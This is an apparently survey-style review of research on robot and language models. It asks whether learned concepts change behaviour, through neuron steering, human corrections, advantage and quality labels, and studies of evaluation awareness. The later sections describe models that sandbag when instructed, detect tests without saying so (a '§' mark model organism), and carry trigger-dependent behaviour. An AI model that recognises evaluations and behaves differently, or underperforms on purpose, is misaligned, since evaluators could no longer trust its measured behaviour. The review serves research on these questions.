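where e_t is the target minus the current value. The first term responds to the present error, the second to errors that have built up, and the third to how quickly the error is changing. If the hand is 0.5 m below its target, the errors so far add up to 2, and the last error was 0.6, the strength is 2 + 1 − 0.1 = 2.9. The researchers keep it between 0 and 20.

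Their second version is a small network that sets a separate strength for each neuron. They train the network separately for each task by reinforcement learning, rewarding both the steering and success at the task.

The table shows the mean height of OpenVLA's hand and its success rate when Babu and colleagues tried to raise the arm.

| LIBERO tasks | No steering | Fixed strength 20 | PID controller | Learned controller |
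|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.832 m, 58.0% | 0.723 m, 10.0% | 0.828 m, 54.0% | 0.804 m, 57.0% |
| Goal | 1.056 m, 77.5% | 1.041 m, 41.0% | 1.058 m, 79.0% | 1.062 m, 82.0% |
| Object | 0.212 m, 72.0% | 0.203 m, 33.5% | 0.210 m, 76.0% | 0.211 m, 77.0% |
| Spatial | 1.068 m, 78.0% | 1.058 m, 25.0% | 1.068 m, 75.0% | 1.072 m, 79.5% |

Strong fixed steering made the robot fail most tasks and lowered the hand on average. In the speed experiments, it cut average success from 71.4% to about 2%. The controllers preserved success but hardly changed the motion. Mean height rose by at most 6 mm, and the learned controller changed mean speed by less than 2% on every set of tasks. Babu and colleagues argue that mean height doesn't show the effect, because the hand has to come down to grasp things. They prefer to add up how far the hand is above a threshold over the whole run. Under the learned controller,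 that total also changed by less than 10%, and it fell on LIBERO-Goal.

The choice of neurons may be part of the problem. Babu and colleagues drew them from the neighbourhoods of the words "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward". The PID controller applies one strength to all the selected neurons, so trying to raise the arm could also strengthen the neurons chosen for "down".

The results are better on a second benchmark, SimplerEnv, where OpenVLA picked up and placed objects. The learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and success from 40% to 48.9%. Fixed steering was faster, at 25.2 cm/s, but its success rate was 14.9%. The learned controller was trained for success as well as speed, so its higher success rate may come from that training rather than from the motion words.

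### Whether the words find the right directions

*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (Tcheng and Zhu, 2026) repeated the method on OpenVLA-OFT and measured how high the arm carried objects. When 20 "up" neurons were steered at strength 10, the arm carried a bowl about 7 mm lower on two tasks and about 3 mm higher on a third. Average success on eight tasks, which included the third but not the first two, fell from 96% to 63% at that strength and to 2% at strength 20.

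The policy could carry things higher. Tcheng and Zhu used reinforcement learning to adjust its weights through only 256 trainable numbers, rewarding it for carrying objects higher. This raised the bowl by 65 mm on average. When they scaled the adjustment down to 60%, the bowl still went 32 mm higher, and success on the eight other tasks was 93%. The "up" neurons were apparently the wrong place to intervene in this policy. This policy was trained differently from the one Häon and colleagues used, so the failure doesn't disprove the original results, but it suggests that they don't transfer reliably.

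OpenVLA is also unusually easy to disrupt. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the internal state at one middle layer with a reconstruction that kept 99.9% of its variation cut OpenVLA's success rate from 68% to zero. π0.5 stayed above 95% after the same kind of replacement. A change in OpenVLA's movement is therefore weak evidence about what a steering direction does, unless it is compared with a control that disturbs the network equally.

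*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) has such controls and gives the clearest evidence that steering works. The researchers split OpenVLA's internal states into many component directions without using labels, then fixed one component at a high value. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, the arm then moved 5 to 22 cm in the expected direction within twenty steps. The share of steps in that direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random directions of the same size, and other components, raised that share by at most 8 percentage points. One component was not enough for the other two kinds of movement, both of which were downward.

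This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, because the researchers changed the internal state and the arm's motion changed with it, while comparable disturbances had little effect. It shows that some internal directions control the arm. It is less certain that a word's meaning is a good guide to those directions, and the evidence for this is mainly the "low" and "slow" results from the UR5.

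### Motion words and facts about the situation

"Slow", "up" and "left" describe the movement itself. Every step in a demonstration has a length and a direction, and a policy can't predict the step without representing both in some form. The UR5 data included low and high paths to the same basket, so steering with the "low" neurons only had to bring out a movement the policy had already learned.

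"This is an evaluation" describes the robot's situation and doesn't correspond to any particular movement. OpenVLA might contain a neuron whose top tokens are "test", "exam" and "score", and a researcher could overwrite it in the same way. But the success of steering with "slow" gives little basis for predicting what the arm would do.

No study seems to have strengthened or weakened a VLA's internal direction for being watched, tested or corrected and then measured how the robot moved. *SayDo* (2026) looks for suspicion of a test, but in the written reasoning of general models that control a robot. The work on "safe" neurons on the UR5 comes somewhat closer to such a test, since safety can be a fact about the situation, but Häon and colleagues never steered these neurons separately from the "slow" ones.

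The closest experiment to one on oversight is about danger. In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions around single concepts such as "gasoline" and "toxic", then extracted a direction for each concept from a VLA's internal states. When the hazardous directions were strongly active during a task, they weakened the strongest ones by 60%. OpenVLA's success rate on hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of gasoline on a lit stove, fell from 84.7% to 7.8%, while its success rate on harmless tasks fell only from 78.6% to 75.8%. The results for π0.5 were similar.

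But these directions probably represent what the instruction says rather than a judgement that the situation is dangerous. If the policy recognised danger and held back because of it, weakening that recognition should have made the hazardous tasks succeed more often. They succeeded less often, as expected if the robot could no longer tell which object to fetch. Wen and colleagues report whether tasks succeeded, but not whether the arm slowed down, stopped or took another path.

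*Beyond Behaviour* (2026) tests how VLAs respond, without steering, to scenes in which something harmful happens. The internal states of the vision and language parts changed more than in calm scenes, but controlling for motion and appearance in the images reduced the difference to about a third of its original size. In GR00T N1.7, the language states stayed unusual even with that control. The policy's first movements still tended to go towards the danger.

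## Human corrections: spoken commands, takeovers and quality labels that change movement

Outside such experiments, people usually correct a robot by telling it to move differently, taking over its controls, or grading its attempts for use in later training, rather than by editing its internal states. All three are forms of oversight that can change how a robot moves. But unless a robot has to know what a correction is for the correction to work, these changes don't show that robots act on what they know about oversight.

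### From a spoken correction to a movement

*RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) built a policy that a person can correct with a few words during a task, for example when the robot reaches for a can and starts to close its gripper too early. The policy uses the same 55-billion-parameter vision-language model as the larger version of RT-2 and queries it twice for each movement.

1. The first query contains the camera image and the task, "pick coke can". The model answers with a short phrase, such as "close gripper".
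2. The second query contains the image, the task and the phrase. The model answers with action tokens.

With o for the image, g for the task, z for the phrase and a for the action, the policy is

π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) × π_l(a | o, g, z)

The operator corrects the robot by pressing a key and entering "move arm forward" by keyboard or microphone. The software uses this phrase as z instead of the model's own choice. The second query turns the phrase into a displacement of the hand, and the arm continues towards the can. The operator can then keep the phrase, change it or return control to the model.

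RT-2's written plan also put text between the instruction and the action, but it named an object to fetch, while RT-H's phrases name movements. Belkhale and colleagues used software to label each step of a demonstration with a phrase describing how the arm moved, such as "move arm up and right", which produced more than 2,500 different phrases. On one set of held-out demonstrations, RT-2's error in predicting the action was 30.2 and RT-H's was 24.9. When the researchers gave RT-H the correct phrase, its error fell to 17.9.

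On eight difficult tasks with ten trials each, RT-H beat RT-2 by an average of 15%, which apparently means percentage points. When an operator corrected the phrases, RT-H succeeded almost every time.

Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, allow freer corrections, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider". They use two separate networks. A high-level policy looks at recent images and chooses a command, l_H, and a low-level policy turns the command into joint movements. When a person speaks, their command l_user replaces the high-level policy's:

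π(a | o) = π_L(a | o, l_user) if the person intervenes, and π_L(a | o, l_H) otherwise

The researchers tested this on a two-armed robot that packed bags, made trail mix and cleaned a plate. Live corrections raised its success rate from 15% to 50%. The researchers then trained the high-level policy on the recorded corrections and left the low-level policy unchanged. The robot reached 45% without live help, so the high-level policy had learned to give better commands.

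In both systems, the policy that produces the movement gets no input showing whether a person or the model chose the words. The same phrase in the same scene therefore gives the same probabilities for the possible movements. A correction can work even if the robot has no representation of being corrected or of what a correction is. The low-level policy of Shi and colleagues isn't a VLM, so it couldn't answer questions about corrections.

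Operators collecting data for this system say aloud what they are about to do, and press one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction. The researchers use the pedal signal to remove the movements just before a correction from the training data, since these were probably mistakes. But the policy's input doesn't include whether a command was an instruction or a correction.

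### Corrections that name no movement

"Move arm forward" describes the wanted movement, but many corrections don't. If a robot throws away a cup and someone says "that wasn't trash", the robot has to infer that it should take the cup back out. *Hi Robot* (2025) uses a hierarchy of vision-language-action models to follow open-ended instructions. In such a hierarchy, the upper level can interpret the remark and write a command such as "take the cup out of the bin". An operator who objects to a robot controller's refusal similarly relies on the model to interpret the objection.

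Knowledge about corrections most plausibly matters here. A model that understands that people object to mistakes may choose a better command than one that only matches words with objects. But that knowledge affects the movement through the command, which is text a researcher can read, and the lower level would do the same if someone typed that text directly.

Intermediate commands can also teach a robot new tasks. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA from Physical Intelligence that a person can coach with commands like "open the air fryer" through unfamiliar tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. After the researchers trained a high-level policy on the coach's instructions, the robot did the tasks alone about as well as with a live coach, although nobody had recorded new movements for those tasks. The company's earlier models did very badly in the coaching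 tests because they couldn't follow the individual commands well enough.

### Takeovers as training data

In a takeover, an operator interrupts the policy and steers the robot by remote control until the problem is solved. The policy doesn't control the robot during this time, so the takeover can change how the policy moves the robot only through later training.

Training on human takeovers can make a robot perform worse. When Belkhale and colleagues trained RT-2 on 30 episodes with takeovers for each of their eight tasks, its average success rate fell from 25% to 13%. They suspect the operators' movements differed too much from those in the original data. RT-H improved when it trained on the same number of episodes with corrected phrases, perhaps because its own policy had produced the movements.

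Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) use takeovers more successfully in *π∗0.6*. Their method, RECAP, trains a VLA on movements labeled as good or bad.

1. The robot attempts a task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and operators take over during some of them.
2. A second network, called the value function, learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing the task.
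3. The software compares these predictions before and after each movement to estimate whether the movement helped.
4. The VLA trains on all the data, with the result of this comparison as text in its input.

The reward is −1 for every step, 0 for the last step of a success and a large negative number for the last step of a failure. In a run that is going well, the value V of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of a movement compares what happened over the next 50 steps with what the value function expected:

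A = (r_t + … + r_{t+49}) + V(o_{t+50}) − V(o_t)

Suppose the robot is about 200 steps from a folded shirt, so V is −200. Fifty steps later it is only 120 steps away. The advantage is −50 − 120 + 200 = 30, because the robot saved 30 steps compared with what the value function expected. If it had fumbled and were still 190 steps away, the advantage would be −50 − 190 + 200 = −40. (Amin and colleagues rescale the values, which doesn't affect the idea.)

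The input contains the words "Advantage: positive" if A is above a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. The label comes after the instruction and the predicted subtask but before the action, so it affects only the action.

Amin and colleagues make an exception for movements from takeovers, which they always label positive, regardless of the value function's output. This assumes that experts always correct the robot well, although Amin and colleagues also warn that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) uses the same rule for a humanoid robot in shops, so the practice isn't limited to one company.

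Human takeovers and the robot's own good movements both get the label "Advantage: positive", so the label doesn't show whether a person was in control. The VLA learns to make movements like the operator's when it receives those words.

### What the words "Advantage: positive" do

The trained policy is π(a | I, o, ℓ), where I is the label, o contains the images and the robot's joint positions, and ℓ is the instruction. Training minimises

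L = −log π(a | o, ℓ) − α log π(a | I, o, ℓ)

The first term trains the policy to predict the action without the label, and the second trains it to predict the action with the label. In practice, the researchers leave the label out of 30% of the examples instead of tuning the weight α. They set the label to positive when the robot runs.

In an invented example, the robot makes 100 recorded movements in the same situation, gripping a shirt by its collar in some and by its hem in others.

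| Movement | Labelled positive | Labelled negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip the collar | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Grip the hem | 8 | 52 | 60 |

A policy that imitates all the data without labels grips the collar 40% of the time. With "Advantage: positive" in its input, it grips the collar in 32 of 40 cases (80%). Adding ten takeovers in which operators gripped the collar to the data raises this to 42 of 50 (84%).

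The effect can be made stronger with the formula

π̂(a | o, ℓ) ∝ π(a | o, ℓ) × [π(a | I, o, ℓ) / π(a | o, ℓ)]^β

With β = 1, this is the policy with the positive label. With β = 2 and the original 100 movements, the collar gets a weight of 0.4 × 2² = 1.6 and the hem gets 0.6 × (1/3)² ≈ 0.067, so the policy grips the collar 96% of the time. Amin and colleagues use low or moderate values because high ones can make the robot move too aggressively.

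The software assigns "Advantage: positive" according to an action's results, so the label helps predict the action, unlike a label that records whether somebody scored a demonstration. In the example, the advantage label gives about 0.34 bits of information about where the robot grips the shirt.

But the objective doesn't require the policy to use the ordinary meaning of "positive", and the calculation would be the same if the labels were "blue" and "green". Even within RECAP, the standard for "positive" varies by task. For most tasks, the researchers set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's own attempts count as positive. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, they chose about 10%.

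### How much the takeovers contributed

RECAP improved the robot's performance. The table shows how much data Amin and colleagues collected for each task and how the number of successful completions per hour changed after this training.

| Task | Attempts without takeovers | Attempts with takeovers | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up 50% |
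| Assembling boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Doubled |
| Folding varied laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
| Making espresso | 414 | 429 | More than doubled |

The final policy succeeded in over 90% of trials on every task except varied laundry. On T-shirts and shorts, it did much better than two other reinforcement learning methods trained on the same data.

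The T-shirt result shows that the labels can improve a robot without any takeovers. It is harder to say how much takeovers add, because the paper never compares the same task with and without them. The tasks with takeovers improved more, but they also had more room for improvement. In a separate experiment, RECAP taught the robot to fold a shirt with its collar facing up, with 97% success. The main text says this needed no intervention data, but the appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for it, so this experiment can't show how much takeovers add either.

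Amin and colleagues also don't report what the robot does when only the label changes to "Advantage: negative". That test would be the most direct evidence that the words control the movement. The whole system's improvement makes it likely that they do, since the policy trained on many poor movements and still performed well when given the positive label.

### Speed, quality and mistakes in the prompt

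π0.7 uses more detailed labels. It has a VLM backbone of 4 billion parameters and an action expert of 860 million, and its prompt can describe how an episode went as well as what the robot should do:

- Speed is the length of the episode in time steps, rounded to the nearest 500.
- Quality is a score from 1 to 5 that a person gives the whole episode.
- Mistake is "true" or "false" for a shorter stretch of movement, also according to a person.

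During training, these labels describe what happened in the recording, but when the robot runs, they tell the model what users want. Ai and colleagues then always ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed matching the fastest 15% of episodes for the task. They leave out all three labels in 15% of training examples, and sometimes leave out individual labels, so that the model can work with incomplete prompts.

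The labels let the model learn from poor data without copying it. Suppose people flatten a shirt properly in 95% of the best recordings but in only 70% of all recordings. A policy trained to imitate all the recordings without labels will tend towards 70%. One trained with labels and prompted with "Quality: 5" can stay near 95% and still learn from the worse recordings what a badly crumpled shirt looks like.

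Ai and colleagues tested this with recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it, with and without the labels. Performance kept improving as they added labelled data, even though the average quality of the data fell, but adding data without labels could make the robot worse.

They also removed the labels from the full model, which then did worse on all the tasks taken from the RECAP experiments, especially in successes per hour. This shows that the labels are useful in training, but not how the robot responds to each one. The researchers removed all three together, and they don't report asking for quality 1 or for a mistake.

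In the speed label, a higher number means slower work, the opposite of what most people would expect. "Speed: 8000" stands for an episode of 8,000 steps, which takes 160 seconds on a robot that runs at 50 steps a second, while "Speed: 2000" stands for one that takes 40 seconds. If the model follows this label as its developers intend, it must have learned that meaning from the robot data rather than from the ordinary use of the word.

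### Whether the meaning of the labels helps

These results show that evaluative words can control a robot's movement when training pairs them with different actions, but not that the robot applies a general concept of evaluation or correction. For example, a robot trained with RECAP might respond to "Advantage: positive" and ignore "your supervisor would approve of this".

π0.5's training probably never paired prohibitions with different actions, and the policy nearly always ignored the prohibitions that Grant and colleagues gave it. Its backbone may well have been able to explain what "do not" means.

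The backbone's understanding of words might still help. A model that already connects "positive", "good" and "well done" could learn the label faster and respond correctly to similar words that were not in its robot training data. Web knowledge would then affect movement, even though the robot training data first linked the label to movement.

RT-H provides some evidence for this. When Belkhale and colleagues replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, performance fell sharply, although the numbers distinguished exactly the same movements. One explanation is that the VLM had already learned what "forward" and "left" mean. Another is that phrases share parts. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and close gripper" share their first three words, so the model can apply what it learns about one to the other, which arbitrary numbers don't allow.

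A second comparison also supports the explanation based on shared parts. The researchers grouped similar actions automatically and gave each group a number. When these numbers replaced the phrases, the robot did only slightly worse overall, and it did better on the two hardest tasks, opening and closing a jar of pistachios. Labels without meaning can therefore work well if they divide the movements usefully.

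Dalal and colleagues' test of scrambled direction words is stronger evidence that meaning matters, because the scrambled words were just as consistent as the correct ones but helped much less. Both experiments concern words that describe movements, though. Unlike "left", a label such as "good" has no fixed relation to the arm's path, because doing well may mean moving left, moving right or staying still, depending on the task.

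π0.7 also generalises to some unusual language. It followed instructions such as "pick up the object I would use to eat soup" much better than the company's earlier models. It could even act against habits in its training data. The recordings showed people putting trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, and when the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.7 did far better than its predecessors. In another reversed task, moving food from the microwave to the fridge, it needed an additional model that generated pictures of the intended result.

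This makes it more plausible that π0.7 could understand a new description of quality. But the unusual instructions named objects and places, and the quality labels kept their trained form. Neither Ai and colleagues nor Amin and colleagues report a test with new labels or paraphrases, such as "Quality: excellent" or "Advantage: good". If a robot responded to these as it does to the original labels, but not to unrelated words in the same position, that would be good evidence that the backbone's knowledge helps.

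Even then, a label could work for a reason that has little to do with its meaning. π0.7's training data include many episodes in which Physical Intelligence evaluated its earlier models, and performance fell when the researchers left these out. None of the labels they describe marks an episode as an evaluation. Suppose they added "Evaluation: true" to those episodes and "Evaluation: false" to demonstrations by people. The label would probably affect the robot's movements, because the earlier models moved differently from people. But the robot could learn to move like an earlier model when it reads "Evaluation: true" without connecting the word to being tested.

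## Facts about evaluation in text models: when a learned description changes behaviour

A robot trained with the label "Evaluation: true" would learn the label from examples of movement. Web text about evaluations describes how people test machines, but contains no examples of how to move in response. Researchers have studied whether a description alone can change behaviour in text models.

### A chatbot that answers in German

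In 2023, Berglund and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether a learned description changes a model's behaviour. They invented seven chatbots, each with one habit. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark answers with a country's international calling code.

1. They trained GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on sentences such as "The Pangolin AI replies in German". The training data never showed any of the seven chatbots answering a question.
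2. They then gave the model a chatbot's name and a question. The prompt contained neither the description nor an example of the habit.
3. They counted an answer as correct if it followed the description. The model had to answer immediately, without reasoning in writing first.

GPT-3 scored 2% before this training and at most 6% after training on up to 300 copies of each description. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in their automatic scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Examples of other chatbots at work did not help unless the data also contained paraphrases.

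Models recalled a description much more easily than they acted on it. Even the smallest models learned to state what a chatbot does, but larger ones were better at doing it. This was partly because larger models were better at following descriptions in general, since small models also did worse when the description was in the prompt. The runs that compared sizes also included examples of three other chatbots' tasks, so they don't measure the effect of descriptions alone.

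A second test required the model to combine two documents. One said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, another said that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model, LLaMA-13B, averaged 9%, although GPT-3 models answered in German on most questions with one version of the prompt. A robot that applied web knowledge to its own test would face a similar problem.

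A weak effect can grow if later training rewards the behaviour. Berglund and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B by reinforcement learning to write film reviews as Pangolin, with the reward

R(y) = sentiment(y) + 10 × german(y)

Here sentiment(y) measures how positive the review y is, from 0 to 1, and german(y) is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. A model that had not been trained on the descriptions of Pangolin never obtained the larger reward, and its reward levelled off at about 0.95. A model that had been trained on them wrote 88% of its reviews in German after 500 training steps, and its reward reached 9.16. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes produces, and the descriptions presumably led the model to produce some reviews in German. Afterwards the model tended to answer in German under other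 chatbots' names too, so the behaviour no longer depended on the description of Pangolin.

### When descriptions and examples disagree

The training data contained no examples of Pangolin answering in English to contradict its descriptions. A robot's training data consist largely of examples, which may show different behaviour from what the text describes. *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) created this kind of conflict by training Llama-2 7B Chat on conversations in which the assistant always refused medical questions and always helped with broken objects. The training data also included statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain body parts that never appeared in the conversations.

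They compared a model M, trained on conversations and statements, with a model D, trained on the conversations alone:

effect = s × [log(p_M(help)/p_M(refuse)) − log(p_D(help)/p_D(refuse))]

The sign s is +1 if the statements call for helping and −1 if they call for refusing, so a positive result means the model moved in the direction the statements described. The average shift was 0.58 nats (95% confidence interval ±0.36). A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, and a shift of 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

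The effect of that shift depends on the starting probability. A 1% chance of helping becomes about 1.8% (Meinke and Evans give 3%, which doesn't fit their own figure), while a 50% chance becomes 64%. A description can therefore change the outcome of a close decision but have almost no effect where examples have made one response nearly certain.

In a second experiment, the models wrote profiles of teachers. In the examples, 80% of teachers from one continent were men, while the descriptions gave a majority of women for a country that was not in the examples. The table shows the average effect in nats.

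| Test | GPT-3, 0.4B | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 6.7B | GPT-3, 175B | Llama-2, 7B | Llama-2, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description and prompt both name the country | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Description names the country, prompt names its capital | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Description names cities, prompt names the country | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

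The effects with cities show that the models did more than match a country's name with the words "male" or "female". But if the examples alone led a model to give a 20% probability to a female teacher, 0.52 nats would raise it only to about 30%, whereas a model that followed the description would give about 90%. Size helped much less than it did with the chatbots. The largest GPT-3 model is more than 400 times the size of the smallest, but the effect on it was less than twice as large.

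### A constant push inside the model

A model can learn something surprisingly simple in such cases. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train Gemma 3 12B to choose either risky or safe options, without telling it which were risky. The model could then describe itself as inclined to take risks or avoid them. The researchers examined what the weights added by LoRA contributed at each word.

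LoRA's contribution pointed in almost the same direction at every word, even in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The training had in effect added a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that pushes the model towards a general concept. When Wang and colleagues converted the vector for safe choices into words, the words included "cautious" and "lowering". They also trained a steering vector directly, without LoRA, and got the same kind of generalisation.

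These experiments suggest that a model can apply what it has learned in new situations without a chain of inferences. They don't show that Pangolin's description also worked through a steering vector, because they ran in the opposite direction from the chatbot tests. The models learned from examples and then described themselves or named a hidden city or function.

A constant vector could explain behaviour that appears only during tests. Wang and colleagues also trained a single vector that, although added every time, made the model choose riskily when a trigger phrase was present and safely otherwise. Later layers apparently made the vector's effect depend on the trigger. The model did not learn to report that the trigger existed.

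Work that Wang and colleagues cite also found that models given documents about their own training changed their behaviour accordingly.

### From clues back to the fact

The chatbot tests gave the model a name and asked for the behaviour that went with it. To recognise a test, a model has to do the reverse and work back from clues to the concept that explains them. A model that learns a fact in one direction can't always use it in the other. Berglund and colleagues found that training a model on the statement that a certain man was mayor of a town did not make it more likely to name him when the question began with the town.

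In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) used similar invented chatbots to test inference from clues. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of the chatbots, then put examples of one chatbot's answers in the conversation and asked the model for its name. After reading German answers, the model was more likely to call itself Pangolin, the chatbot that answers in German. It struggled with the other two. One of them, Axolotl, uses mostly words that begin with vowels, but after reading such answers the model was less likely to call itself Axolotl than with no examples.

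The descriptions still affected learning. When Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o in stages on answers with increasingly many words beginning with vowels, the version already trained on descriptions of Axolotl adopted the pattern more strongly. As with the German film reviews, the description made a difference once training had begun to favour the behaviour.

Clues that a robot is being evaluated, such as a clipboard or tape on the table, would usually be weaker than an answer in German. Each clue has several possible explanations, so the model would have to combine the clues.

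### Probes that separate tests from ordinary use

Asking a model whether it is being tested suggests the answer, because the question mentions testing. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, therefore trained linear probes on the internal states of Llama-3.3-70B. They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen test prompt higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

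The best probes from six training sets scored between 0.64 and 0.83. A random direction scored 0.52 and a classifier using only prompt length scored 0.58, so the probes detected more than prompt length.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether these directions controlled behaviour. With ordinary instructions, the model answered 58.6% of questions about hazardous knowledge correctly. When they told it to underperform, accuracy fell to 15.6%. Steering along the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a sentence to the prompt stating that the model was in deployment recovered 83%, bringing accuracy to about 51%. The direction from which a probe could best detect this fact therefore had little influence on the answers, even though the model could use the fact when it was written in the prompt.

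Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, extended this work to six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. At each model's best layer, the probe separated benchmark questions from real user conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But another language model, used as a judge, found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's written outputs. Probe scores barely predicted whether an output would mention testing, with correlations below 0.19, about the same as for random directions.

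Benchmark questions and user conversations also differ in topic and style, so the probes may partly detect those differences. Steering gives better evidence that the direction is related to evaluation. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the internal states towards the evaluation side, the models mentioned being tested more often, with increases of 0.2 to 1.5 points on the judge's scale of 0 to 3. So a direction can change what a model says about testing even if it doesn't predict what the model says without steering.

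In the two models whose training stages could be compared, the separation between tests and ordinary text prompts existed before the models were trained as assistants. If this holds for other models, a VLA's backbone may make the same distinction before it is trained on any robot data. This finding does not show whether the backbone can recognise a physical test from camera images.

### A model that marks tests with a section sign

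A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Donnelly and colleagues report an example from the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, while its predecessor identified 12.5%. But the newer model mentioned the evaluation unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for the older one.

To separate the two, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to show, through a visible habit, when it recognised an evaluation (*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*).

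1. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose X100 models add the sign "§" to an answer whenever they believe they are being evaluated.
2. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on these documents. The model began to use the mark, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested.
3. They trained it further on edited answers that kept the mark and left out this reasoning.

In the second step, a description again changed behaviour, this time in a model that could reason in writing. The finished model is weaker evidence of this effect because the third step included examples of the mark in use. The table shows how often the model used the mark when the prompt identified it as an X100 model.

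| Type of prompt | No information about testing | Told that it was being evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 94.3% |
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 62.1% |
| Harmful tasks with tools (AgentHarm) | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Misconduct by an agent (Agentic Misalignment) | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The trained model used the mark mostly on prompts formatted like test questions. The original Qwen model had sometimes remarked that a harmful request looked like a safety test, but the trained model rarely marked such requests unless the prompt mentioned an evaluation. When told that it was not being evaluated, the model almost never used the mark, even on exam questions. The mark therefore depends on the concept of evaluation as well as on the format.

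Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the mark from internal states before it appeared. The best linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.66 across four sets of prompts, and the best of the other methods reached 0.72. A probe built from the same 16 pairs that Heidari and colleagues used did no better than chance (median 0.49). In one set of prompts, some questions began with "Answer" and others with "Make", and the first word alone predicted the mark with an AUROC of 0.97, so a probe could score very well there without detecting any recognition of a test.

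The last two rows of the table matter most for robots. In tasks with tools, the model hardly ever used the mark, even when the prompt said that it was being evaluated. Donnelly and colleagues attribute this to how different these tasks looked from the prompts in their training data. The model may still have understood the statement, but its trained habit did not carry over to the new format. Both formats are text, and a robot's movements are much further from exam questions than tool use is.

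A model may also recognise a test without changing its more consequential behaviour. Donnelly and colleagues review earlier studies with mixed results. In some, awareness of a test changed how safely a model behaved, while in another, adding or removing thoughts about being tested had at most a small effect on open models' answers.

### Correct reasoning followed by the wrong choice

The tool-use failure could come from unfamiliar training data, but models sometimes fail to act on a conclusion they have just written down. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave Gemma2 27B a bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly presses one of several buttons and tries to collect as much reward as possible. They asked the model to apply a standard rule called UCB. In its common form, the rule gives button i the value

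UCB_i = average reward_i + √(2 ln t / n_i)

where t is the number of presses so far and n_i is how often the player has pressed button i. The second term is a bonus for buttons the player knows little about. If n_i is zero the bonus has no limit, so the rule tries every new button before it repeats an old one.

The model identified the right button in 87% of its written calculations. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried. The correct answer was in its context, and the action was a word from the same vocabulary as the calculation.

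When the researchers arranged for every button to be tried at the start, Gemma2 27B played almost as well as the rule itself, so it could use information once it had it. Its main weakness was that it explored too little. After reinforcement learning on their own reasoning, smaller Gemma2 models explored more and lost less reward, a change that Schmied and colleagues describe as narrowing the gap between knowing and doing. A model that imitated an expert's choices did about as well as the rule even without any written reasoning, much as a robot can learn a movement from demonstrations without being able to explain it.

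*Scaffolding the Strategist* (Singh, 2026) reports a more extreme result from questions about a market game. Two cafés choose their locations and prices, and the model has to work out things such as a rival's costs from the rival's prices. Another language model judged separately whether each response identified the right principle and whether it applied that principle correctly. GPT-4.1-mini identified the principle in about 37 of 135 responses and applied it correctly in one.

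The model never played the game, so "doing" here means completing a calculation. Singh attributes the failure to weak multi-step reasoning, and the model may have known a slogan without being able to derive its consequences. GPT-5-mini did better. When its instructions separated principles, predictions and decision, it stated the right principle as often as it applied it, each in 25.9% of responses. Singh concludes that this closed the gap, but the same table lists a remaining gap of 14.8%. The equal rates and the remaining gap are compatible if some responses contained only the right principle and just as many contained only the right application.

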